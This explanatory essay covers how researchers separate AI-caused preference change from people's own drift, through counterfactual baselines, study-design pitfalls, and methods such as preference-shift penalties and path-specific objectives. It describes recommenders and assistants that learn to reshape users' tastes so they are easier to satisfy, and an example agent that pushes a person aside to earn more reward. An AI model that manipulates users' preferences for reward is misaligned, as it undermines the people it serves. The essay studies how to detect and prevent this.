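# Telling AI-caused preference change apart from a person's own change over time

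## Why a changed preference is hard to trace to its cause

People change what they want as they age, have new experiences and spend time with other people. Talking to an AI system every day for months may also change what they want. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human wishes, want to tell these two kinds of change apart. Some build mathematical models in which an AI system can alter the person it serves, and others run experiments on people who use chatbots or social media feeds. Both groups find this hard because an observed change is the combined result of everything that happened to the person, and the AI system was only one of those influences.

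Nora, an invented user, is 39 when she starts using an AI assistant in January for email and planning, and later for talking through her day. In January she ranks a promotion above free time, and a year later she ranks them the other way round. The assistant may have contributed, since its replies tended to favour rest over extra work. But during that year Nora also turned 40, her father fell ill, she made friends with a colleague who works four days a week, and she listened to a long podcast series about burnout. A research team also asked her several times to rate her priorities, which made her think about them. Any of these could have changed her ranking without the assistant, and several may have acted together.

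Nora's chat history would not be enough to show what changed her preference. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), who built *HorizonBench* to test whether assistants keep up with users' changing preferences, point out that real conversations do not record when or why a preference changed. The same history can fit several explanations. Nora's log might show that she mentioned her father's illness in April and first turned down overtime in June, but not whether she turned it down because of the illness, the assistant or something she never typed. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by generating artificial users, so that they knew the event behind every change, which is not possible with a real person like Nora.

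A preference is a person's ranking of some things above others at a given time. A value is a broad, slow-changing preference, such as openness to change. Psychologists have long used questionnaires to measure values. A reward function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes more, and is the usual way to represent preferences for a machine. A Markov decision process is the standard model of decisions made in sequence. It has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to the next, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to find the policy that collects the most reward on average. For Nora's assistant, a state might be her calendar together with the conversation so far, and an action might be a reply.

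The reward function in this standard model stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, object that real people change, and that the AI system may be part of the reason. They extend the model so that the reward function can change and the system's actions can affect it, which lets them define influence formally.

The plain definition also needs the idea of a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if something had been different. Here, the counterfactual is Nora's year without the assistant. If the assistant changed her, she would have turned out differently in that year, but nobody can observe it because it never took place. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for limiting how far AI systems may shift people's preferences, therefore treats preference change as natural in itself and compares it with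 the path that preferences would take under a reference policy.

### Observed change, own drift and influence

Own drift is the change in a person's preferences that would have happened without the AI system in question. Influence is the difference between how the preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed without it. It follows that

observed change = own drift + influence

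Suppose a questionnaire scores how much weight Nora gives to free time, from 0 to 100. Let A be her score at the start, B her score after a year with the assistant, and C the score she would have had after the same year without it. Her own drift is C − A and the assistant's influence is B − C. C cancels when these are added, so they sum to B − A, the observed change. A and B are the only scores anyone can collect, and C can't be worked out from them, so they can't be used to determine how much of the change came from drift and how much from the assistant.

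Researchers therefore estimate C from other people. Suppose assistant users average 40 at the start and 55 a year later, while comparable non-users go from 40 to 50. The users' average rose by 15. The non-users' change of 10 is the estimate of own drift, which leaves an estimated influence of 5. Reporting the full 15 as the assistant's effect would overstate it threefold.

The before-and-after figure can also understate the assistant's influence. If the users had stayed at 40 all year while the non-users went from 40 to 50, the before-and-after figure would be zero and the estimated influence would be −10. The assistant would have kept its users from changing as they otherwise would have. Surveying only the users would not reveal this effect, which is known as lock-in.

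If people decided for themselves whether to use an assistant, the two groups may not be comparable even though both scored 40, because they may already have been changing in different ways. *16.4 Threats to Internal Validity*, a chapter of a methods textbook, lists this problem as the interaction of selection and maturation, in which groups that look alike at one point would have grown apart anyway. For example, people who take up an assistant to reorganise their days may already be rethinking how they spend them.

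The usual remedy is a control group, made up of people randomly assigned not to receive the treatment. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, still a standard reference, call random assignment the only way to make groups equivalent at the outset, and they reject matching people on background characteristics as a substitute. They add that random assignment makes groups equivalent only within statistical limits, and works better with more people. Even then, the 5 is an average over the group and does not show how far the assistant moved Nora in particular, which is harder to determine.

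"Without the assistant" also needs a definition, because people in a control group still do something with that time. Campbell and Stanley warn that comparing a treatment with no treatment actually compares it with whatever the controls did instead. In the trial behind *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the controls played word games, so strictly the results compare a companion chatbot with word games. On day 7 the chatbot users reported more desire to connect socially than the controls did (1.95 against 1.46), while loneliness did not differ significantly.

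In other trials, the baseline that stands in for "without the system" is even further from not using the system at all. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week experiment with 981 people in which the control condition for the mode of conversation was ordinary ChatGPT in text form. This design can show whether one way of using ChatGPT changes people more than another, but not how they would have changed without a chatbot.

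There is a further difficulty with the sum itself. It suggests that a change comes in two separate pieces, one belonging to the person and one to the assistant, and often it will not. Suppose that the big event of the year is illness in the family, and that someone could see all four versions of the year for people who start at 40:

| Score after one year | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
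|---|---|---|
| No illness in the family | 40 | 42 |
| Illness in the family | 50 | 55 |

Alone, the assistant adds 2 points and the illness adds 10, but together they add 15, which is 3 more than the sum of their separate effects. The definition of influence attributes those 3 points to the assistant, because it compares two years that both include the illness (55 − 50 = 5). A researcher studying the effect of family illness on assistant users would calculate 55 − 42 = 13 and attribute the same 3 points to the illness. Both calculations are correct for the question they answer. The equation still balances, but the assistant's influence depends on what else happened that year, and without the illness it would have been 2 points instead of 5.

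There is some evidence that influence depends on circumstances in this way. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used the same four-week experiment to ask whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues. Preferences moved towards AI and away from humans only when the daily conversations were personal. A divorce or a bereavement gives a person more personal things to talk about, so the events that cause a person's own change may also affect how much an assistant influences them.

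One cause can also act through another. If the assistant suggested the lunchtime class where Nora got to know the colleague with the four-day week, then the colleague's effect on her is part of the assistant's influence, because the two would not have become friends without the assistant's suggestion.

### What can go wrong in a before-and-after comparison

A company that looks only at its own users has just before-and-after figures. Campbell and Stanley used this design (measure one group, treat it, measure it again) as a "bad example" to set out rival explanations for a change.

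History means the specific events that occur between the two measurements. In a 1940 classroom study, students were reading Nazi propaganda when France fell, so the news seemed a likelier cause of their changed attitudes than the reading. For assistant users, the event might be a wave of layoffs that makes a whole profession care less about promotion. The longer the gap between measurements, the more such events can occur, and a year is long enough for many. An event must affect much of a group to shift its average noticeably, but her father's illness is enough to change Nora's preferences.

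Li and colleagues studied how much private events change people's preferences. They followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences before a new experience they had planned, then again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events that went ahead and had complete ratings, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by three or more points on a seven-point scale. This before-and-after figure doesn't isolate the effect of the events, because it leaves out cancelled events, which might have shown how much people's ratings vary when nothing happens. The share also depends on the threshold, rising to 69.6% with a cut-off of one point. The participants were an unusual group, since 87% of them worked in data annotation or AI training.

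Maturation is change that happens in people simply because time passes. Nora's turning 40 is an example, and so is recovery from a difficult period. *Quasi-Experimental Research*, a chapter of a university textbook, cites a review in which people on waiting lists for depression treatment improved by 10 to 15% on average before being treated. Someone who starts confiding in an assistant during a miserable month will often want different things half a year later, however the assistant replied.

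Researchers can make a changed preference harder to trace by choosing people for their extreme scores, because extreme scores tend to move towards the average at the next measurement. In Campbell and Stanley's worked example, the group mean is 10, nobody truly changes, and those who scored 7 the first time average 8.5 the second. If a study recruited only people with an unusually strong preference for AI company, their measured preference would probably be weaker the second time even if nobody had truly changed.

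Measuring people can itself change them, an effect called testing. Campbell and Stanley mention that people who sit an intelligence test for a second time gain as much as three to five points on average, and that the first weigh-in of a slimming study may be enough to start people losing weight. A survey that asks every fortnight how often you confide in a chatbot instead of a friend may well prompt you to ring the friend. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to study long-term chatbot use, adds that people who know researchers are logging their conversations may talk to the chatbot differently. The instrument can change too. If a language model reads Nora's chats and scores her values, and the researchers replace that model in June, her score may jump even though her values haven't changed.

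Attrition, which Campbell and Stanley call experimental mortality, is the loss of participants during a study. If five users score 30 and five score 50, the average is 40. If three of the low scorers then leave, the remaining seven average just over 44, even though nobody's score has changed. Comparing the same people at both dates removes this artefact, but the result then holds only for those who stayed, and in a study of an assistant these may be the people who liked it most.

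In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) contacted the participants in a five-week experiment a year later and heard from 114 of the original 149, which is a normal loss. They retained 69 of the 89 people assigned to use a chatbot daily (78%) and 45 of the 60 who had carried on as usual (75%). The similar rates are somewhat reassuring, but Campbell and Stanley caution that different kinds of people may still have left each group. They suggest comparing the first-round scores of those who left with those of the people who stayed. The 60 people who carried on as usual also weren't a baseline of non-users, because they could keep using whatever AI they already used.

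A randomised control group controls for most of the factors on this list. Layoffs, ageing, repeated questionnaires and the drift back from extreme scores affect both groups alike, so subtracting the control group's change from the other group's removes them. Subtraction does not remove interactions between these factors and the AI. If answering a questionnaire about loneliness makes people more receptive to a chatbot's sympathy, the trial will measure a real effect, but it may hold only for people who have first answered such a questionnaire.

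### Three people who could judge the assistant

Separating drift from influence is more than a technical problem because people disagree about what the assistant ought to do. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. In a second version, the assistant was trained to increase her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health did this better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the original request.

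Three versions of a person could serve as judge: the person at the start, the person now, and the person who would have developed without the system. They can disagree. Suppose Nora's scores for free time match the group averages, which are 40 at the start, 55 now and 50 without the assistant. Her firm offers her the promotion, the assistant encourages her to decline, and declining suits anyone who scores above 52. Nora as she was last January would object to the advice, and so would Nora if she had never had an assistant. Only Nora as she is now would approve, and the assistant helped to shape her current preference.

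If the threshold is 45 instead, the present Nora and the Nora without the assistant both approve, and only the Nora of last January objects. An assistant that kept acting on her January preferences would be pushing for a job she would have stopped wanting even without its influence.

Neither the starting Nora nor the present Nora is an ideal judge. The assistant can't influence the starting Nora, and researchers can record her wishes in advance, but she doesn't know about her father's illness. The present Nora has to live with the decision, which is a strong reason to listen to her. But training that rewards an assistant for satisfying her also rewards it for making her easier to satisfy. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) makes the general point that the relationship shapes the preferences the system is supposed to match.

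The Nora who would have developed without the system is not automatically the wisest of the three, although she seems to avoid both objections because she has lived through the year without the assistant's influence. If the assistant persuaded the real Nora to see a doctor about her exhaustion, the Nora who never went is a poor judge of whether that was a good thing. We also can't ask her, so we have to infer her opinion from a mathematical model of how people change, or from other people who went without the assistant, and either inference could be wrong about Nora.

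## A simulated recommender compared with random recommendations

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gave an early mathematical model of how people would develop with and without a particular recommender system. Recommender systems are the software that picks which videos, songs or posts to show each user. The researchers used past choices to predict, before a new recommender's release, how it would change its users' preferences. They then trained a recommender with a penalty for changing those preferences. They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up.

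They were mainly worried about recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. If the reward is engagement, such as clicks, the system has an incentive to move users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, as does an assistant trained to satisfy Nora. A myopic recommender, which maximises engagement only on the next item, has no such incentive, but it can still shift people's preferences as a side effect.

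### Estimating preferences from choices

Carroll and colleagues write a user's preferences at step t as a list of numbers, u_t, and each item of content as a list of the same length, x_t. The value of an item to the user is u_t · x_t, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In their experiments both lists are points on a circle, so a preference is an angle. The value is the cosine of the angle between the preference and the item, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

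At every step, the recommender shows the user a selection of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. The company's records contain the slates and picks but not the user's preferences. Those are part of a hidden internal state, which also includes anything else that affects the user's later behaviour, such as what she expects the feed to show next. This state can change after every slate.

Inferring preferences from picks requires a rule for how people choose. Carroll and colleagues assume that this rule is known and use a version of the conditional logit model, in which the probability of picking an item is proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by e^(β u·x). The higher β is, the more consistently people pick what they like. If half of a slate matches a user's taste exactly (u·x = 1) and the other half is at right angles to it (u·x = 0), she picks a matching item 73% of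 the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 4.

The assumption is strong but hard to do without. Someone who clicks on a cooking video may love cooking, or may click fairly carelessly and prefer something else. Without a choice rule, the same clicks fit many combinations of tastes and clicking habits. Carroll and colleagues add that earlier simulations of preference change assumed even more, since their designers specified the whole process by which preferences change.

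The new method learns that process from data with a small (two-layer) transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The network takes a user's slates and picks so far and outputs a probability distribution over her next preferences. The choice rule combines this distribution with the next slate to give each item a probability. Training adjusts the network to make the item she actually picked more probable. The training data never include her true preferences, so the network learns only which preferences would explain the picks.

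To predict the effect of a new policy, the researchers start from a user's real history. The network estimates her preferences, the new policy draws a slate, and the program simulates her choice from it and adds that choice to the history. They repeat these steps until the chosen date, run the whole simulation many times and average the results.

A simulation that starts from today's users starts with people the old recommender may already have changed, so Carroll and colleagues trained two more networks. One works backwards from a user's later picks to her initial preferences, and the other works forwards from there under a different policy. Together they estimate how that particular user would have developed with another recommender from the beginning, which is the missing score C in Nora's sum. The backward step recovers only her initial preferences, not the rest of her internal state,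 and these counterfactual predictions were somewhat less accurate than the others.

### Natural preference shifts and the penalty

Predicting that preferences will shift doesn't establish whether the shift is bad. Carroll and colleagues chose a few "safe shifts" that they trusted not to be particularly problematic and treated a large departure from these as a reason for concern, without trying to define bad shifts.

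The crudest definition of a safe shift allows no change at all, so any departure from the user's initial preferences counts against the recommender. To allow for users' own drift, Carroll and colleagues introduced natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes in a user who had access to all content, could take all of it in, and had full control over how her preferences developed. Because no such user exists, they substituted a user who receives random recommendations, which at least are not chosen to serve any aim. They describe this as an approximation to having no recommender system.

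They then measured how far the induced preferences were from the safe ones:

D = sum over all steps of the average of (x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe)

Here x_t is the item the user picked under the recommender being tested, u_t is her preference under that recommender, and u_t^safe is her preference under the safe shift. Suppose the recommender has moved her preference to 270 degrees, and it would have been at 80 degrees with random recommendations. If she picks an item at 270 degrees, the item is worth 1 under her current preference and −0.98 under the preference she would have had, so this step adds 1.98.

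D compares two opinions of the same items, and these can match even when the preferences differ. If the recommender had moved her to 250 degrees and she would otherwise have been at 290, an item at 270 would be worth 0.94 to both versions of her. That step would add nothing to D, although the two preferences are 40 degrees apart. D can also be negative, if the person she would have been likes the items more than she does.

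The training objective is engagement minus the two distances, each with a weight. Write E for the value of the chosen items under the user's current preferences, I for their value under her initial preferences and N for their value under her natural preferences. The objective is

E − ν₁(E − I) − ν₂(E − N) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)E + ν₁I + ν₂N

Carroll and colleagues gave all three terms of their 2022 objective equal weight, which corresponds to setting both ν₁ and ν₂ to one third, so each of the three possible judges from Nora's case counts equally. They describe this as hedging their bets.

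### What happened to the simulated users

The simulated users began with preferences around 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20. After each slate, they expected future feeds to contain more of whatever was most common in the current one, and their preferences tended to move towards ones that would make them enjoy those feeds. Carroll and colleagues made β, which sets how consistently a user chooses, depend on the user's preferences, with a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a higher peak of 4 at 270. Users who choose more consistently produce more engagement, so a recommender can gain by moving preferences towards either peak, and the one that produces the most engagement is 140 degrees from where users started. The researchers built in this incentive on purpose and acknowledge that real settings need not contain it. The experiment can therefore show whether the method detects and prevents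 such a shift, but not how often real recommenders cause one.

The data consisted of 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, 7,500 for training and the rest for checking. Half came from a recommender that showed the same even mix as the random recommender 80% of the time, so at least about 40% of all slates matched the baseline. That makes the baseline easier to estimate than it would be from the logs of a platform that rarely showed anything like a random feed.

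Under the random recommender, users' preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted towards 80 degrees. Reinforcement learning without a penalty concentrated them strongly around 270 degrees, and the myopic recommender did so less strongly. The table gives the average total value of the items that users picked, according to each of the three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used to value the items | Myopic, no penalty | Reinforcement learning, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Reinforcement learning, penalty |
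|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

(The sums are the paper's own and differ from the columns by up to 0.02 because of rounding.)

Unpenalised reinforcement learning had the highest engagement (7.49), but it led users to choose items that, on balance, they would have disliked if they had received random recommendations (−1.09). With the penalty, the sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05 and engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it leaves reinforcement learning with less engagement than the unpenalised myopic recommender, which a company choosing between them would certainly notice.

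The sum is also weaker evidence than it looks. The penalised recommender was trained to increase it, so a score of 16.05 shows that the training worked but not that the users were better off. The argument that they were better off depends on plots showing that their preferences stayed closer to the initial and natural ones, and on the reader agreeing that pushing everyone's preferences to 270 degrees is undesirable. The paper tries to strengthen that second point by asking what we would think if the circle were a political axis.

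The last column also shows that the items the penalised users picked were worth more under their initial preferences (6.21) than under their current ones (5.28). The recommender was serving their old preferences better, which is uncomfortably close to lock-in.

The figures in the table come from training and scoring with the true rules of the simulation. Carroll and colleagues then repeated the exercise with the learned network in place of those rules, as a company would have to with real users. Scored with the true preferences, the penalised recommender reached a sum of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36, so the penalty still worked. Scored with the network's estimates, the sums were 15.15 and 7.17. The order is right, but the estimate for the unpenalised recommender is more than twice the true figure. Its score under random-recommendation preferences was estimated at +1.48, when the true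 score was −1.83. A designer relying on these estimates alone would have picked the better recommender but badly underestimated how far the other one had changed people's preferences.

### Whether a random feed can stand in for no feed

Random recommendations also influence people. In the simulation they moved users from around 130 degrees towards 80, partly because users adapted to the feed they expected. The simulated users also had to pick something from every slate and couldn't close the app, so the experiment has no equivalent of life without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues mention that each slate could include a "choose nothing" option, but they did not add one.

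Random recommendations also reflect whatever is in the catalogue. The simulated content was spread evenly around the circle, but a real catalogue may not be so balanced. If 60% of a platform's videos were about football, a random feed would be about 60% football, and users who adapt to their feed would come to like football more. The baseline for "natural" preference change would then depend partly on which videos the platform had acquired.

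A study of real people suggests that the order in which they see content can affect how much they enjoy it, even when the content isn't personalised. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, paid US crowdworkers to rate 50 comics from five genres on a nine-point scale. Both groups read the same comics, but one group of 40 people read the genres in rotation, while the other group of 38 read ten comics from one genre, then ten from the next. Liberal political cartoons scored 0.57 points higher in rotation (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84), and the difference between the groups was statistically significant for three of the five genres. People who rarely read comics preferred the rotation and daily readers preferred the blocks, although these subgroups had only 16 to 23 members each.

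The session took less than half an hour, so the differences may reflect boredom more than any lasting change in taste. They still complicate the use of a random recommender as a baseline. Neither order was personalised, and either could be considered neutral, but a researcher would have measured different preferences depending on which one served as the baseline.

A random baseline is even harder to define for an assistant like Nora's, because a chatbot composes its replies instead of picking them from a catalogue, as a recommender does. We would learn nothing about how she would have developed without the assistant from giving her random strings of words.

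Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, liked the idea of penalising the wrong kind of shift but thought that "the execution is lacking", criticising the use of random slates to define natural shifts. Their main objection, which would apply to any baseline, is that some users welcome being changed. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on the dishes. A recommender that brought this about would move that person away from both their initial and their natural preferences, so the 2022 penalty would apply to it.

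Ashton and Franklin conclude that a recommender must learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. They concede that a recommender could then aim to change the meta-preferences instead. I think their objection to the penalty is correct regardless of this remedy, because distance from a baseline measures how much a recommender has changed someone, not whether the change was good or bad. Carroll and colleagues accepted part of this from the start, warning that their list of safe shifts was incomplete and would penalise some harmless recommenders. In the 2024 paper, they make the same point against the general objective of judging by naturally evolved preferences, which gives up on helping people improve beyond their natural development. They also define influence there relative to a policy that does nothing, instead of a random one.

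### The assumed choice rule

The preference estimates depend on the choice rule, and there are no real preferences available to check them against. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that several different beliefs about a user's preferences can predict exactly the same choices. This caused no trouble in their simulation, because the mathematical form they gave the network's output was enough to lead it to good estimates. With real users, a company could check only whether the network predicts the next choice correctly, so it would not know whether the estimates were good.

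In tests where the rule used moderately incorrect values of β, the estimates remained close to the best possible ones, but larger errors made them worse. Errors in β also made predictions of users' choices less accurate, which a company could use to improve the rule.

But real users may depart from the rule in ways that no value of β describes. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) asked 750 people to listen to songs on a music player built for the experiment. They told some participants that the algorithm mainly used their "likes" and "dislikes", and others that it mainly used how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much, because participants were adjusting their behaviour to what they believed about the algorithm. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences in musical taste explain the gap,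 and what people did in the player had no effect on which songs they heard.

In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants reported doing something similar on the platforms they normally use. Some ignored content they liked because they feared being shown too much of it, and others kept separate accounts for different moods.

This is a serious problem for predicting preferences under a new recommender. Suppose a company announces that its new system learns from likes, and users start liking more items. A model that treats picks and likes as evidence of taste would infer that the new system had strengthened users' preferences, when they had only changed tactics. Clicks under the old system, which the 2022 method learns from, would also be a poor guide to clicks under the new one.

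### Work with real users since 2022

Carroll and colleagues described their work as a first step in an idealised setting, and it is still best read that way. Each training run took less than 30 minutes on a laptop. Later studies with real users, such as the comics and music-player experiments, have tested individual parts of the approach, including fixed preferences and the choice rule.

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, followed real listeners for longer. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who did not particularly know or like electronic music. Participants spent four weeks without recommendations, four weeks receiving a daily mix on weekdays, and four more weeks without recommendations. They were randomly assigned to receive either more or less diverse mixes. Porcaro and colleagues found that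 diversity made listeners more open to electronic music, and that the recommendations helped loosen both positive and negative preconceptions about it.

Both groups received electronic music, so there was no control group without recommendations. The study also illustrates a problem with penalising every preference shift, since many people would be pleased to discover a kind of music they enjoy.

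Large platforms can test a choice model far more thoroughly. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly divided Netflix users into eight groups of about a million each and changed their recommendations for five weeks. Each group saw more of one category, such as films rather than television series, and less of everything else. The experiment tested whether the paper's model of viewers' choices correctly identifies the causal effect of a recommendation. The 2022 simulation had no such check, because its choice rule and its users were both written for the study. But the Netflix experiment measures choices, and someone may watch more films because more are on the screen, without liking them any better than before.

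On a working platform, the recommender also keeps learning during the experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. The researchers changed what users saw for one campaign week and compared that week with the period before it and the weeks after. They kept the campaign short and narrow so that they could separate its immediate persuasive or novelty effects from the effects of the recommender updating itself on the new data. If people are still watching more of the promoted videos a month after such a campaign, they may have acquired a taste for them, or the algorithm may have learned from the campaign week to keep showing them. In the 2022 simulation, the researchers didn't have to infer the cause because they could look up the slates and the true preferences.

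Outsiders can rarely run experiments like these. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders proprietary, partly because companies fear that people would game them. It also notes that the companies face perverse incentives in demonstrating manipulation by their own systems.

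## Training an agent that gains nothing from changing the user

The 2022 penalty required an estimate of how much a recommender had changed its users' preferences, and a judgement about which changes were safe. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead try to remove the agent's incentive to change preferences. They train the agent (a system that chooses actions to collect reward) on a score that doesn't rise when the user's preferences become easier to satisfy. They aim to spare designers what they call the "unenviable task" of writing down which preferences users ought to have.

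### Delicate and stable states

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs. People don't agree on a ranking of beliefs that could be turned into a reward, and a system trying to change them could do a lot of damage. A part of the world can also be subtle for other reasons, such as legal ones. Designers could easily reward a trading system for pushing a share price up, but the law may treat that as market manipulation.

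Removing the incentive to change a delicate state protects people only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives rough handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, because most people can think critically and are subject to many influences that pull in different directions.

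### The causal diagram

The method starts from a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one item to another means the first directly affects the second. For a recommender, the diagram has four kinds of item: the action (which video to show), the user's preferences, the rest of the state (such as her viewing history and how often she opens the app) and the reward. The action affects both the preferences and the rest of the state at the next step. The preferences and the rest of the state both affect the reward, and each also affects its own next value and the other's.

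*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a test for whether such diagrams allow an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive over a variable if, roughly, it could earn a different reward by setting that variable independently of everything else. A diagram allows the incentive exactly when arrows lead from the action through the variable to the reward. User preferences meet this condition because the video affects the user's tastes, which affect her clicks.

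Farquhar and colleagues break the route by deleting every arrow that leads from the action, or from the rest of the state, into the preferences. Deleting only the direct arrow would leave an indirect route through her viewing history. The deletions change only the diagram that the designers use for scoring, and the real user's tastes still respond to what she watches.

### Scoring an action with preferences it did not cause

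The path-specific objective scores a candidate action in three steps. The designers choose a default action, work out what the user's preferences would have been after it, and then calculate the candidate's total reward with those preferences in place of the ones it would really have produced. If a is the candidate, ā the default and Z(ā) the preferences that would follow the default, the score is

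U(a, Z(ā))

where U is the total reward. The formal definition also subtracts the default action's own total, but this is the same for every candidate and does not affect the ranking.

Suppose a recommender shows a user one video a day for two days and earns a point per click. On day one, she would click a gardening video with probability 0.6 and a gossip video with probability 0.5. If the recommender shows her gossip on day one, she comes to like it and clicks gossip on day two with probability 0.9. If it shows her anything else, she clicks gardening on day two with probability 0.7, because spring is coming. On day two, the recommender shows whichever video she is more likely to click.

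If the default action is a weather forecast, which doesn't change her tastes, her day-two preferences under the default include the effect of spring but not the taste for gossip.

| Video on day one | Day-one clicks | Day-two clicks, actual preferences | Ordinary total | Day-two clicks, default preferences | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
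| Gossip | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Gossip scores higher than gardening under the ordinary objective because it gets 0.1 fewer clicks on day one but 0.2 more on day two. The day-two gain comes entirely from her changed taste, so the path-specific objective leaves it out and gardening scores higher.

The objective still needs a baseline, and Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to get one. The most principled is to simulate how preferences would develop under a trustworthy default policy. If that is impossible, designers can use a rule of thumb for how preferences usually develop, or freeze them at their current value. Freezing would ignore the spring in the example, so it suits cases where designers expect preferences to change little.

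All three methods remove the agent's incentive to change the user, even if the estimated preferences are wrong, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on anything the agent's action affects. A wrong estimate still does harm, because the agent learns to serve tastes that the user would never have had. The 2022 penalty doesn't guarantee that the incentive is removed, because it depends on measuring the distance between two sets of preferences.

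### When the user has changed anyway

An agent trained this way still reacts to changes in the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues show this with an invented game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent does so. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long route.

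They then made the agent take a random action one time in ten, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. Afterwards it took the short route, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43. They consider this desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to the world as it is.

A recommender that behaves this way avoids lock-in. It will show a user gossip whether she got the taste for it from her friends or from its own earlier recommendations, because the general method starts its forecast from her present state at every decision. For Nora's second year, the forecast would start from her score of 55 for free time, including the 5 points that came from the assistant. "Without the system" here means without it from now on.

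### The content-recommendation experiment

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated news service taken from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. A click earned the recommender one point and made the clicking user's type more loyal, so users of that type visited more often. By assumption, users also became more interested in whatever topics they saw.

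The recommenders were small neural networks that kept learning during the 2,000 steps of each run. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring ones replaced the worst. Without any safeguard, this process gradually favoured recommenders that attracted predictable users and made their tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate, meaning that a recommender should gain nothing from changing them. They let recommenders influence loyalty, because a service may earn loyalty by being good. They then changed the score used to select recommenders so that it counted the clicks users would have made with baseline preferences. One set of baseline preferences came from a uniformly random recommender, as in the 2022 simulation.

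Across 100 runs, users' preferences ended up closer to their starting point with the safeguard than without it. The three baselines did about equally well, with the simulated default policy marginally ahead. Accuracy barely dropped, loyalty changed as much as it did without the safeguard, and training took less than 15% longer. The paper plots the drift in preferences but doesn't state the size of the reduction.

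They also tested the remedy from the 2020 paper, which moves recommenders between separate groups of users so that none can benefit from its own earlier influence. It seemed to work at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences drifted more.

The drift continued under every method. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often and so changes their preferences faster, whether or not it gains from doing so. Farquhar and colleagues present this as evidence that removing the incentive doesn't guarantee safety when preferences are unstable. The experiment can't show how unstable real preferences are, because its designers wrote the instability into the simulation's rules.

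*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* describes how an outlet that publishes inflammatory content may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. This can happen without any individual's preferences changing, and the path-specific objective would do nothing to discourage it because it leaves loyalty unprotected. Leaving loyalty unprotected is even more doubtful for a companion chatbot, because a user's growing attachment to it may be the very thing that worries people.

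### Influence without an incentive

An agent with no incentive to influence the user can still influence her, as a small change to the gossip example shows. If her probability of clicking gossip on day one is 0.65 instead of 0.5, the path-specific total for gossip rises to 1.35, which beats gardening's 1.3, so the recommender shows gossip to get the day-one click. Her taste for gossip then develops exactly as before. The objective neither rewards nor penalizes the agent for the change in her taste.

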